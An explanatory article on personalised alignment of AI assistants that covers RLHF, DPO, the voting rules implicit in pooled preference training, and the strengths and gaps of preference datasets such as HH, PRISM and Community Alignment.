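# Individual preference data for aligning AI assistants, and why general preference datasets fall short

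## What is preference data, and how does personalised alignment differ from ordinary tuning?

Preference data is a record of which answers people prefer. Companies use it to turn a language model, a program that predicts how a text continues, into an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude that answers questions in ways people find useful. Developers usually combine many people's judgements and tune one assistant on the result. Personalised alignment instead fits an assistant's behaviour to the preferences of the person it serves ("alignment" means getting an AI system to act as people intend). This requires a less common kind of data, in which each judgement is linked to the person who made it.

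### From one choice to a tuned assistant

Suppose a user asks a language model, "What does an HbA1c of 6.1% mean?" HbA1c is a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the past two or three months, and American guidelines class 6.1% as prediabetes. The model writes two answers. Answer A gives the diagnostic range, warns that some anaemias distort the reading and suggests a repeat test in a year. Answer B explains in everyday words what the test measures, says that 6.1% is above normal but below the diabetes range, and lists questions for the doctor. A rater, a person whose judgements are used as training data, reads both and picks B. The prompt, the two answers and the choice make up one preference pair.

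Raters can't judge every answer an assistant might give, so developers train a second model to predict the raters' choices. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors first wrote sample answers, and the team trained GPT-3, then OpenAI's language model, to imitate them. Contractors then ranked between four and nine candidate answers per prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 preference pairs. The team used the pairs from these rankings to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the score.

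The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952, connects scores to choices:

P(y preferred to y′) = sigmoid( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) )

Here x is the prompt, y and y′ are the two answers, r is the score, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. If answer B scores 2.3 and answer A scores 1.3, the gap is 1 and the predicted chance that a rater picks B is 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. The prediction depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to both scores wouldn't change it. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices in the data as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice, which here is 0.31 if the rater picked B and 1.31 if the rater picked A.

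The last stage is reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The assistant produces an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the assistant close to its starting point, because the reward model's scores are reliable only for answers like those it learned from. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. At OpenAI, raters preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the untuned GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

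Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. For any set of scores and penalty for drifting, the ideal tuned assistant is the starting model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its score. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) inverts this relation to work out the scores from the probabilities, so an answer that tuning has made much more probable must have had a high score. One term in the calculation is impractical to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one score from the other. Developers can therefore put the assistant's own probabilities into the formula and train the assistant directly on preference pairs. For the HbA1c pair, training makes B more probable relative to A. The adjustment is largest for pairs that the assistant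 still ranks in the wrong order. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as the longer procedure. It uses the same pairs and the same assumption about how people choose, so it also takes no account of who made each choice.

### What ordinary tuning aims at, and whose judgement it uses

Ordinary tuning trains an assistant to have qualities that any user should want. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI wanted theirs to be "helpful, honest, harmless", meaning that it should help users with their tasks, not fabricate or mislead, and not harm people or the environment. These aims can conflict when a user asks for something dangerous. The team told raters to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

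The judgements came from about 40 contractors, mostly English-speaking people in the United States or Southeast Asia. They had not written the prompts, so they had to infer what the writer wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they aligned the model to the preferences of a specific group, whose judgements were shaped by the instructions, the pay and the researchers who wrote the instructions.

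Anthropic, the developer of Claude, gave its raters more freedom, largely letting them define "helpful" and "harmful" by intuition. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers chatted with a model and picked the more helpful and honest of two replies at each turn. For a separate dataset, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. At one stage, roughly 20 people had supplied about 80% of the data. Workers and researchers agreed on only about 63% of choices. Even so, when scoring models were trained on helpfulness data alone, the gap between two replies' scores predicted raters' choices in aggregate at very nearly the rate the formula implies.

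Paid workers still supply preference data. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its data workers, according to an extract on ConductAtlas, a catalogue of clauses from technology companies' documents. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* mentions that user feedback, and data that users have explicitly permitted, may also be used in training. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that managers and clients tend to decide which values count, and that the workers who supply the "human preferences" often have little say.

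### Adding the user to the formula

Personalised alignment changes one thing. The reward becomes r(x, y, u), where u stands for the user, and the formula applies to each person separately:

P(u prefers y to y′) = sigmoid( r(x, y, u) − r(x, y′, u) )

Suppose a nurse and a worried patient both ask about the HbA1c of 6.1%. If B scores one point higher than A for the patient and one point lower for the nurse, the patient has a 73% chance of choosing B and the nurse has a 27% chance. A reward without u must use the same gap for both people. If each contributes one choice, with the patient choosing B and the nurse choosing A, the best-fitting gap is zero, which gives both a 50% chance of choosing B.

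*A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the goal of personalised alignment as giving every user an assistant whose answers score as high as possible under that user's own reward. The personal versions can share most of their parameters, or a single model can receive different information about each user, so this need not require millions of separate models.

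The data has to change along with the formula. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) represent each record as a prompt, a preferred answer, a rejected answer and a user. Ordinary practice discards the user and settles disagreements by majority vote or a similar rule. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) consider the user field easy to add, because an anonymous code number is enough and whoever collects the data already knows which rater made which choice.

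Most definitions of personalised alignment also limit the role of personal preference. Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized Alignment*, give precedence to helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and apply personal preference only within the limits of those principles.

| | Ordinary tuning | Personalised alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Target | One reward, r(x, y), for everybody | A reward for each person, r(x, y, u), within common limits |
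| Source of data | Mostly hired raters, whose names drop out of the record | The users themselves, or raters with a code number on every choice |
| What counts as an error | An answer that most raters would reject; a dissenting rater is noise | An answer that this user would reject, even if most people like it |
| How success is tested | Raters in general, including new ones, prefer the tuned model | Each person prefers the version fitted to them |

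The difference in the last row matters in practice. Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four of the groups and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% for the new raters and 72.4% for those the models were trained on, which is reassuring for an assistant meant to serve everyone but doesn't show that it suits any particular person. Dong and colleagues therefore report accuracy for each user, since a good average can hide a person whom the model serves badly. They also note that people do not always repeat their own choices, so a person's consistency limits how much a model fitted to them can improve on a pooled one.

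The most direct test is to go back to the people who gave the ratings. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) re-recruited 530 participants from 52 countries two years after they had rated answers for an earlier dataset. Each participant talked with four models without knowing which was which. One of the models had learned from that participant's own ratings.

### Differences that are not differences of quality

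All of this assumes that people can disagree about an answer without one of them being wrong. The nurse and the patient disagree mainly because their expertise differs. The nurse knows what HbA1c measures and wants the range and the sources of error, while the patient needs the explanation that the nurse would skip. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) uses much the same contrast between a medical professional and a patient, and describes such differences as "not disagreements about quality".

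Two nurses with the same training can still differ in taste, with one preferring a bulleted list and the other a short paragraph. Differences in values go deeper. One patient wants to hear the odds of developing diabetes, including the uncertainty, and decide alone, while another wants a firm recommendation. Gârbacea suggests that a preference for hedged or confident answers may reflect a person's attitude to authority and expertise, in which case an answer halfway between the two may satisfy neither patient. But an answer that calls a reading of 6.1% diabetes is wrong for all four people, and preference data should never teach an assistant to give it.

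Real preference data contains a mixture of all of these. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorted a sample of disagreements by cause, using two datasets in which several raters had judged each pair. Length played a part in 38% of cases in one dataset and 44% in the other, and the level of expertise an answer assumed played a part in 10% of cases in both. Errors in the answers, which raters can miss or weigh differently, played a part in 14% and 24% respectively. These percentages are rough, because one disagreement can have several causes and the researchers who did the sorting agreed with each other only moderately. It is more certain that most disagreements come from individual tastes or vague prompts, and comparatively few from mistakes. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) makes a corresponding distinction for model builders between systematic variation, which a model can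 learn, and random variation, which it cannot.

It is hard to test how well an answer fits a particular user separately from its general quality. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used the language model Gemini 3 Flash to write two answers to each question, one meeting a particular user's criteria and one deliberately avoiding them. On lifestyle questions, human judges rated the two sets 4.88 and 1.44 out of 5 for personal fit, and 4.95 and 4.55 for helpfulness, so the pairs differ far more in fit than in quality. The best reward model picked the answer that met the user's criteria 75.94% of the time in its strongest subject area. Because the main test withheld the user's profile, this figure shows how well a model can judge without knowing who is asking. It can do fairly well because personal criteria overlap with what makes an answer good for anyone.

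The wording of a request also reveals a lot about what the user wants. A nurse might type "pt HbA1c 6.1, no sx, recheck interval?", and a gentle introduction to blood sugar would be a poor answer by anyone's standard. HealthBench, a test of medical conversations described in *Medmarks* (2026), accordingly treats matching an answer to a clinician or a layperson as part of general performance. Kirk and colleagues point out that because different people ask different things, a model tuned on pooled choices can still learn which style suits which sort of prompt. The user term u matters only where the prompt leaves the preference open.

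Knowing that a reader is a patient is evidently not enough to tell exactly what they want. In *Validation of an AI-powered mobile application for personalizing medical note explanations*, 54 participants compared medical notes with AI-written explanations of them. They preferred the explanation in 70.0% of 270 judgements and the original note in 20.7%. Some of that split came from differences between the notes, since the explanations were more popular for some conditions and audiences than for others.

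### Facts about the user, and fairness to many groups

Kirk and colleagues observe that commercial systems typically adapt to users by inserting information about them into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. If the prompt says "The user is a nurse", the assistant still has to guess what this nurse likes from its general training. A preference pair records what the nurse likes, including preferences that the nurse could not put into words. The two approaches differ mainly in the information they use, not in where the system stores it, since developers can also summarise a person's past choices in a prompt. Xie and colleagues count that kind of prompting as personalised alignment. They exclude systems that imitate a user or predict what the user will do next, because imitating a patient well, for example, does not help explain anything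 to that patient.

Pluralistic alignment, the effort to make AI systems serve people with conflicting values, overlaps with personalisation, and some researchers use the terms almost interchangeably. But one version of it asks for a single model that is fair to many groups, and that model may behave identically for everyone, for instance by setting out several positions on a contested question. Zhang and colleagues built reward models that suit this purpose by outputting a spread of scores for each answer instead of a single number. This makes them better at distinguishing answers that divide raters from answers on which raters agree. A developer can use such a model to see that answer A will please some readers and frustrate others, but still needs u to know which of them is asking.

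## What is lost when many people's preferences are merged into one?

Merging preferences means choosing an answer before knowing who will read it. Barreto and colleagues work out what is lost by treating this choice as a guessing game. In each round, a player picks one of two answers to a prompt and earns a point if a random user prefers that answer to the other. Let z be the probability that a given user prefers answer A, and let E stand for the average over all users. A player who must pick before learning who the user is does best by picking the answer with the higher average probability of being preferred, which earns max(E z, 1 − E z) points per round on average. A player who picks after learning who the user is earns E max(z, 1 − z), which is never lower.

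Suppose half of the users prefer A with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.3. The average is 0.6, so the player who picks first picks A for everyone and scores 0.6. The player who knows the user picks A for the first half, scoring 0.9, and B for the second half, scoring 0.7, for an average of 0.8. The whole gain comes from the second half, because the two players pick differently only there. If the second half preferred A with probability 0.6, both players would pick A every time and score 0.75. Merging loses nothing in this game when all users lean toward the same option, even if some lean more strongly than others.

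Barreto and colleagues also describe a subjective question that splits people 51% to 49% between two answers. An assistant that always gives the more popular answer leaves 49% of people dissatisfied every time. One that alternates between the answers in proportion to their popularity leaves everyone dissatisfied about half the time. If each person's preference is firm, an assistant that knows the user can give the preferred answer every time, instead of 51% of the time.

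The same totals could also come from a population in which everyone is nearly indifferent and picks the first answer 51% of the time. In that case, knowing who the user is doesn't help, and a record without names cannot show which population produced it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research that applies social choice theory, the mathematics of collective decisions, to AI. It explains that a single comparison from each person cannot distinguish the two cases either. Under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per person can reveal how many people of each type there are, because people with firm preferences choose consistently and indifferent people do not.

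### The vote inside pooled training

Most prompts have many possible answers, and pooled training has to place them all on one scale. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that under idealised conditions pooled training ranks answers by a voting rule called Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the probability that a random person prefers it to another answer to the same prompt, averaged over the other answers.

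Training raises an answer's score when it wins more comparisons than the model predicts, and lowers the score when it wins fewer. It stops when each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual average. A higher score means a higher predicted win rate against every opponent, so the answer with the best actual average must end up with the highest score. The predictions for particular pairs can still be badly wrong, because only the averages have to match.

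Suppose the question about an HbA1c of 6.1% has three possible answers. Answer A gives only a firm recommendation, B gives a recommendation with the odds behind it, and C gives the odds and leaves the decision to the reader. Of the people who might ask, 55% rank them A, B, C and 45% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Share who prefer it to A | Share who prefer it to B | Share who prefer it to C | Average | Fitted score |
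|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% | 0.53 |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% | −0.99 |

B wins, although A is the first choice of 55% of people. The last column gives the scores that best fit these shares under the Bradley-Terry formula, with A set at zero. These scores imply that 63% of people would choose B over A, but only 45% would. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a similar example with five people and three colours, and calls the result counterintuitive.

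The outcome is defensible because B is nobody's last choice, while A is the last choice of 45%. As Halpern and colleagues put it, Borda favours breadth of acceptability over depth of support. Critics object that the rule can therefore favour bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. An assistant with data on each user's preferences could avoid the compromise by giving A to the 55% and B to the rest.

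Answer C affects the result even though nobody ranks it first. If answers like C made up less than a tenth of the pool that the compared answers are drawn from, A would outscore B. Candidate answers usually come from a language model, which may produce many rewordings of the same answer, so whether A or B scores higher can depend on what the model tends to write as well as on what people prefer. Raters can also exploit C. If the 55% falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 45% and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that Borda counting gives raters this kind of reason to misreport.

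### When the Borda result holds

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen answers, and it assumes that every answer can take any score. A real reward model computes all its scores from shared parameters, so a change to one score shifts others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that the match with Borda requires unrestricted scores. Halpern and colleagues describe constructed cases in which scores are restricted and a reward model scores one answer below another even though every rater prefers the lower-scored answer. Real systems therefore follow the Borda count only roughly, though the scores matched it closely in a small simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues.

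Developers who settle disagreements by majority vote before training change the voting rule, perhaps unintentionally. Training on the majority's verdicts follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many others they beat in a majority vote. A beats both B and C, so A wins, and the 45% now get their last choice.

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that in practice each pair usually has at most one label. They prove that a reward model trained on such data gives its top score to the answer that beats all the others, if there is one, and they offer this as a reason why RLHF works well. But the "majority" for each pair is then a single rater's choice. In the example, a randomly chosen rater would pick B over A 45% of the time, so the proof does not guarantee that the model follows the majority of the wider population.

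Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions and learns from its customers' choices. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose these customers make up 80% of users and each lose one point of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grants, while the other 20% each gain ten. Mentioning the grants benefits users by 1.2 points on average, but 80% of the comparisons count against it, so pooled training teaches the chatbot to leave the information out.

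Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that receives only anonymous comparisons can always rank answers by their average benefit. Pooled training ranks them correctly when disagreement is random variation that follows the same pattern for every answer, but it fails when a particular answer matters a great deal to particular people. They acknowledge that weighting strong preferences more heavily can give more influence to people with extreme views.

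Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that the best single assistant for a mixed population would maximise the average reward across types of user, and that training one requires more information about the raters. Data that shows who preferred what is therefore useful even to a developer with no interest in personalisation.

### Why Arrow's theorem is only an analogy

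People who argue against merging preferences often cite a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. It concerns rules that combine people's rankings of three or more options into one. Arrow proved that no such rule can at once accept every possible set of rankings, always produce a consistent order, respect unanimous preferences, avoid giving one person all the power, and rank any two options solely by how people rank those two. Borda counting breaks the last condition, which is why the presence of C can reverse the order of A and B.

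*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies Arrow's theorem directly to RLHF. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, explain why voting theory must first be adapted. An election has a fixed list of candidates, and theorists often assume that every voter ranks all of them. In RLHF, each rater sees only a few of the unlimited possible answers, and the reward model must also score answers that nobody has rated. Gârbacea therefore uses the theorem only as "conceptual motivation" for the claim that every way of merging preferences involves a choice of values.

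Another reason not to rely on the theorem here is that it applies to groups that need one ranking, such as an electorate choosing a president. Two patients who ask their assistants about their own blood tests don't need to agree on the best answer.

### How much do people disagree?

All of these losses depend on how often people disagree. Dong and colleagues measured disagreement in three datasets: Reddit TL;DR, Personal-LLM and P-SOUPS. For Reddit TL;DR, which contains human judgements of summaries of Reddit posts, they used the five most prolific raters. The users in the other two datasets are simulated.

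| Dataset | Users | Items with any disagreement | Items on which at least 30% of users dissent | How often the majority label matches each user's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit TL;DR | 5 real | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |
| Personal-LLM | 8 simulated | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |

The share of items with any disagreement can overstate how divided users are, because a single dissenter is enough for an item to count. In Personal-LLM, users disagreed on 87% of items, but on most of these only one or two of the eight differed from the rest. One simulated user accounts for much of the dissent, and the majority label matched this user's choice only 33% of the time. A reward model that reproduced every majority label would be wrong about this user about two-thirds of the time, so predicting the opposite label would be more accurate for them.

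P-SOUPS shows almost total disagreement because it was built around opposing tastes, so it is weak evidence of how often real people differ. Only the Reddit figures come from people, and in those the majority label suits all five raters fairly well. Summaries of Reddit posts may leave less room for differences in taste and values than open-ended conversation does.

People also contradict themselves, so Dong and colleagues define the "room for personalisation" as the gap between a pooled model's accuracy and the consistency of a person's own preferences. In the guessing game, this is the gap between 0.6 and 0.8. Even a player who knows each user's leanings exactly can't do better than 0.8, because users sometimes choose against them.

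Dong and colleagues estimate that people's consistency in their own judgements probably doesn't exceed 0.9, but they base this on norms for survey questionnaires, not on repeated judgements of the same answers. If the estimate is right, personalisation could improve on a pooled model that matched every majority label by at most 3 to 9 percentage points, depending on which of the five Reddit raters it served. The simulated users never contradict themselves, so the possible improvement is 67 points for the Personal-LLM user who agrees with the majority label 33% of the time.

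There is some evidence that people's broad wishes are stable. When Kirk and colleagues showed returning participants the instructions each had written for an AI in the original study, 92% agreed that the instructions still represented their preferences. But a person with stable views on how an assistant should behave can still waver between two similar answers.

Personalised training helped more where the data left more room for it. Personalised methods beat the pooled reward model by the widest margin on P-SOUPS, while on the Reddit data nearly every method, including the pooled one, did about equally well. A developer can therefore learn a good deal about whether personalisation is worthwhile before building anything, by asking several people to judge the same answers and asking some of them to do so twice.

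### Is one model good enough?

The Reddit result supports an objection that Gârbacea discusses. Assistants tuned on pooled preferences already serve hundreds of millions of people. If most of them are satisfied, the gain from personalisation may not justify its cost, complexity and safety risks.

Pooling also has an advantage where people agree. Barreto and colleagues compare a set of models that ignore the user with a larger set that also includes models that distinguish between users. If everyone has the same preferences, the best model in the larger set is no better than the best in the smaller one, but finding it may take more examples because the training data has to rule out differences between people that do not exist. This applies to much of what an assistant does, since nobody wants a wrong diagnosis or broken code.

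*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes RLHF as serving a "mythical" user whose preferences best explain everyone's choices. It compares the average benefit the tuned assistant gives real users with the most any single assistant could give under the same limit on how far tuning may move it from its starting point. In the worst case, the shortfall grows exponentially as people's choices become more decisive, and it can be even larger if the two answers in each pair are not chosen independently.

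But *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues) shows that the loss depends heavily on which answers the raters compared. If these resemble the answers the assistant gave before RLHF, the tuned assistant can be nearly as useful on average as the best possible one. Otherwise, some loss is unavoidable, though it stays moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

That is a good defence of RLHF as a way to build one assistant for everyone. It isn't evidence about personalisation, because it only compares one single assistant with another. In the guessing game, the best single choice earns 0.6. A training method that always finds this choice is perfect by the standard of Gölz and colleagues, but it still misses the extra 0.2 available from knowing the user.

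Gârbacea replies to the objection by arguing that satisfaction is not the same as good service, because people who have used only pooled assistants can't tell how much better a personalised one would be. This is true, but they also can't tell whether it would be better at all, so the argument is a reason to compare the two directly and doesn't show which is better.

Her second argument is stronger. Average satisfaction can be high even when an assistant consistently serves people poorly if their preferences differ from the majority's. For example, when Dong and colleagues trained a reward model on pooled data from Personal-LLM, it failed to capture the simulated user's preferences, while a model trained on that user's own choices succeeded.

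Gârbacea adds that the losses accumulate, since a person can be in the minority on formality, level of detail and style at once. Even when a majority agrees on each trait, most people can be in the minority on at least one. If 60% of people share the majority preference on each of three unrelated traits, only about 22% share it on all three. The other 78% would each gain something from an assistant fitted to them, although for many the gain might be as small as a shorter paragraph.

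## Why can existing preference datasets not simply be reused?

Public preference datasets contain hundreds of thousands of choices, but most are unsuitable for fitting an assistant to individuals because they don't record who made each choice or have only a handful of choices from each person. They also rarely record why people chose as they did, their raters come from narrow groups, and the candidate answers are often too similar to reveal differences between people.

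Three datasets show the problems and the progress so far. HH, short for "helpful and harmless", is the data that Anthropic released with *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, describe a later collection that links choices to detailed profiles of the people who made them. Community Alignment, the newest, comes from a team at Meta. That team, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, compares the three:

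| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Choices linked to raters | No | Yes | Yes |
| Median comparisons per rater | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Comments from raters | None | On each conversation | On 44% of comparisons |

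A comparison here means one prompt with its set of candidate answers, whether the rater picked one or scored them all.

### Who chose, and how often

The HH data shows which of two replies a worker preferred, but not which worker chose it. Anthropic surveyed its workers about their age, ethnicity and education, but the survey was anonymous and not linked to their choices. Even the number of raters is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues give 115, with most choices coming from a subset of 28, but Anthropic's own table lists 115 "general" and 28 "select" workers in separate columns, which suggests a total of 143. Outsiders can't add worker IDs to the published data.

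Anthropic also let workers indicate how strongly they preferred a reply, then dropped the weakest preferences and gave the rest equal weight. This is reasonable for training one assistant for everyone, but it discards information that is useful for personalisation, because a person's indifference helps show which qualities they care about.

PRISM links each choice to the person who made it. Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through a website for paid research participants. Each participant first completed a survey about their background, their experience with language models and how important they considered qualities such as factuality and creativity. They also described their own values and wrote a short statement of how an AI should behave, which the researchers call a "constitution".

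Participants then held about six conversations: two on any subject, two on something that reflected their values and two on something controversial in their community. Up to four different models replied to the opening message, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show the number. The model with the highest score continued the conversation, and the participant scored two of its replies at each later turn. Afterwards, participants rated possible reasons for their opening choice and commented on the whole conversation. The resulting dataset contains 8,011 conversations with 21 models and 68,371 scored replies.

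PRISM's code numbers also allowed Kirk and colleagues to invite the same people back for their later experiment. The researchers say that few datasets have the features that personalised training needs.

PRISM still has little data per person. The median participant made 19 comparisons over six conversations, and only about six of these, one per conversation, were between different models. The rest were between two replies from the same model, which are more alike and get closer scores. Models also had to keep their answers to 50 words. This limit prevents length from outweighing other preferences, but it leaves little information about how long people want answers to be.

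Suppose a participant picks the more cautious answer in 12 of 19 comparisons. Someone who didn't care about caution would have about an 18% chance of picking it at least that many times. At the same rate over 67 comparisons, the median in Community Alignment, the participant would pick the cautious answer 42 times, and the chance of an indifferent person doing so at least that many times is about 2.5%. This calculation makes both datasets look more informative than they are, because it considers only one quality, while real answers differ in many ways at once.

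HH and PRISM also have only one rater per prompt. If a nurse and a patient ask different questions and choose different sorts of answer, a developer can't easily tell whether the people differ or only the questions do. Kirk and colleagues found clusters of nearly identical prompts in PRISM, including one in which seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists. Preferences still differed within these clusters, but the replies didn't always come from the same models. Community Alignment allows a cleaner test because at least ten people judged the same set of answers for each of 2,582 prompts.

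### The missing reasons

A choice can be ambiguous even when we know who made it. *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks whether brownies would be acceptable for a school cake drive. The rater prefers an answer that just says yes to one that adds that the brownies may need individual packaging. The rater may like short answers in general, or may already know how to package brownies. An assistant should shorten its later answers in the first case but not in the second.

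Balepur and colleagues tested whether language models can supply the missing reason. They gave nine models prompts from four datasets, including HH, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. For each answer, the models wrote a one-sentence description of a user who would prefer it. Another model, GPT-4o, then read each description and tried to pick the answer it was meant to justify. With descriptions by Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o picked correctly 91% of the time, and its accuracy was only about six percentage points lower for rejected answers than for preferred ones. A doctoral student who rated 80 descriptions found those for preferred and rejected answers plausible, but judged that those for rejected answers would apply to fewer people.

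This is good evidence that a rejected answer often suits somebody, but little evidence of what the rater was thinking. If a model can write a convincing reason for either choice, a convincing reason isn't evidence that the rater had it in mind.

The invented descriptions are still useful for training. A small model trained with DPO on pairs that included them was better at following a user's stated wishes than one trained on the pairs alone. Ten people who described their own needs also found that its answers suited them better. But they had to tell the model what they wanted, and the original data lacks that information. The inferred reasons were least accurate for vocabulary memory aids, and Balepur and colleagues suggest that it may be better to ask raters directly in such specific, subjective domains.

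Asking people to explain their preferences also has limits. In PRISM, the qualities that participants called important in the survey correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for particular choices. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversations, the models or the task design may have interfered. PRISM's written comments also refer to a whole conversation, so they may not explain any particular choice. Community Alignment has comments on individual comparisons. One rater, for instance, praised an answer for its measured advice and for recognising that children develop at their own pace. A developer could learn much more from that comment than from the choice alone.

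### Narrow groups, different instructions

Anthropic recruited most of its HH workers in the United States. Of the general workers who answered its survey, 82% were White, and none of the select workers was over 54. PRISM covers far more countries, but its participants are still disproportionately White, Western and educated.

The choice of raters affects the results. When Kirk and colleagues ordered the 21 models by participants' ratings, one model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than overall, and another ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of this may be chance, since rankings from samples of 100 people were noisy. But even the best single model for the American sample had at most a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite among the four they saw.

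The mix of raters matters even when a system is personalised with each user's own data. When the system has little data from a new user, it has to rely on what it learned from others about how preferences vary. If none of the raters were like that user, it may have learned nothing relevant.

Recruiting a broader group is difficult even for a large company. Zhang and colleagues report that people over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call, and that 69% of the Indian raters were men. The instructions were in English in every country, which may have excluded people with less education. The team could balance a selected group of 2,215 raters by age, gender and ethnicity, but not also by education.

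The instructions can change which answers people choose. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how much answers agreed with users' claims in HH, Community Alignment and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare models. In HH, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, people in Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while those in Community Alignment favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3.

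Ties account for part of the difference, since the two answers were equally agreeable in 70% of comparisons in Community Alignment and 40% in HH. Without the ties, the more agreeable answer still won 59% of the time in HH and 52% in Community Alignment. HH workers were told to pick the more helpful and honest answer, while Community Alignment raters were told to rely solely on their own opinions. The raters, prompts and answers differed too, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues can't isolate the effect of the instructions. A developer who combined these datasets could therefore mistake a difference in how the data were collected for a difference between people.

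### Answers that are too alike

More raters and better records don't help if the candidate answers don't differ in the relevant way. Suppose that part of user u's reward for an answer y is w(u) × t(y), where t(y) is the amount of religious language in the answer and w(u) is how much the user likes it. This part adds w(u) × (t(y) − t(y′)) to the difference in reward between answers y and y′. If neither answer mentions religion, the added term is zero for any w(u), so no number of such choices will reveal w(u). Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith and others a secular one, but raters can express this preference only if they see both.

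To measure how common the problem is, the team compared the values people prefer in answers with the values models express. They used two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and deference to authority, to secular-rational values, such as reason and individual choice. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasise autonomy, tolerance and a say in decisions.

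The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts from a pool of 60, such as requests for productivity tips or a wedding toast, and chose one of four answers to each. Two answers expressed opposite ends of a value dimension, one was balanced, and one was the default answer of Llama 3.3 70B, another Meta model. For the 70% of prompts that concerned the two dimensions above, the researchers scored a secular-rational or self-expression choice as 1, a balanced choice as 0.5 and a traditional or survival choice as 0, then averaged each person's scores.

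People's preferences varied widely within each of the five countries but little between them. The models varied far less than people did. When 21 models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41% of people matched or exceeded the lowest model score on both dimensions. Models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and some gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi. The tested models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

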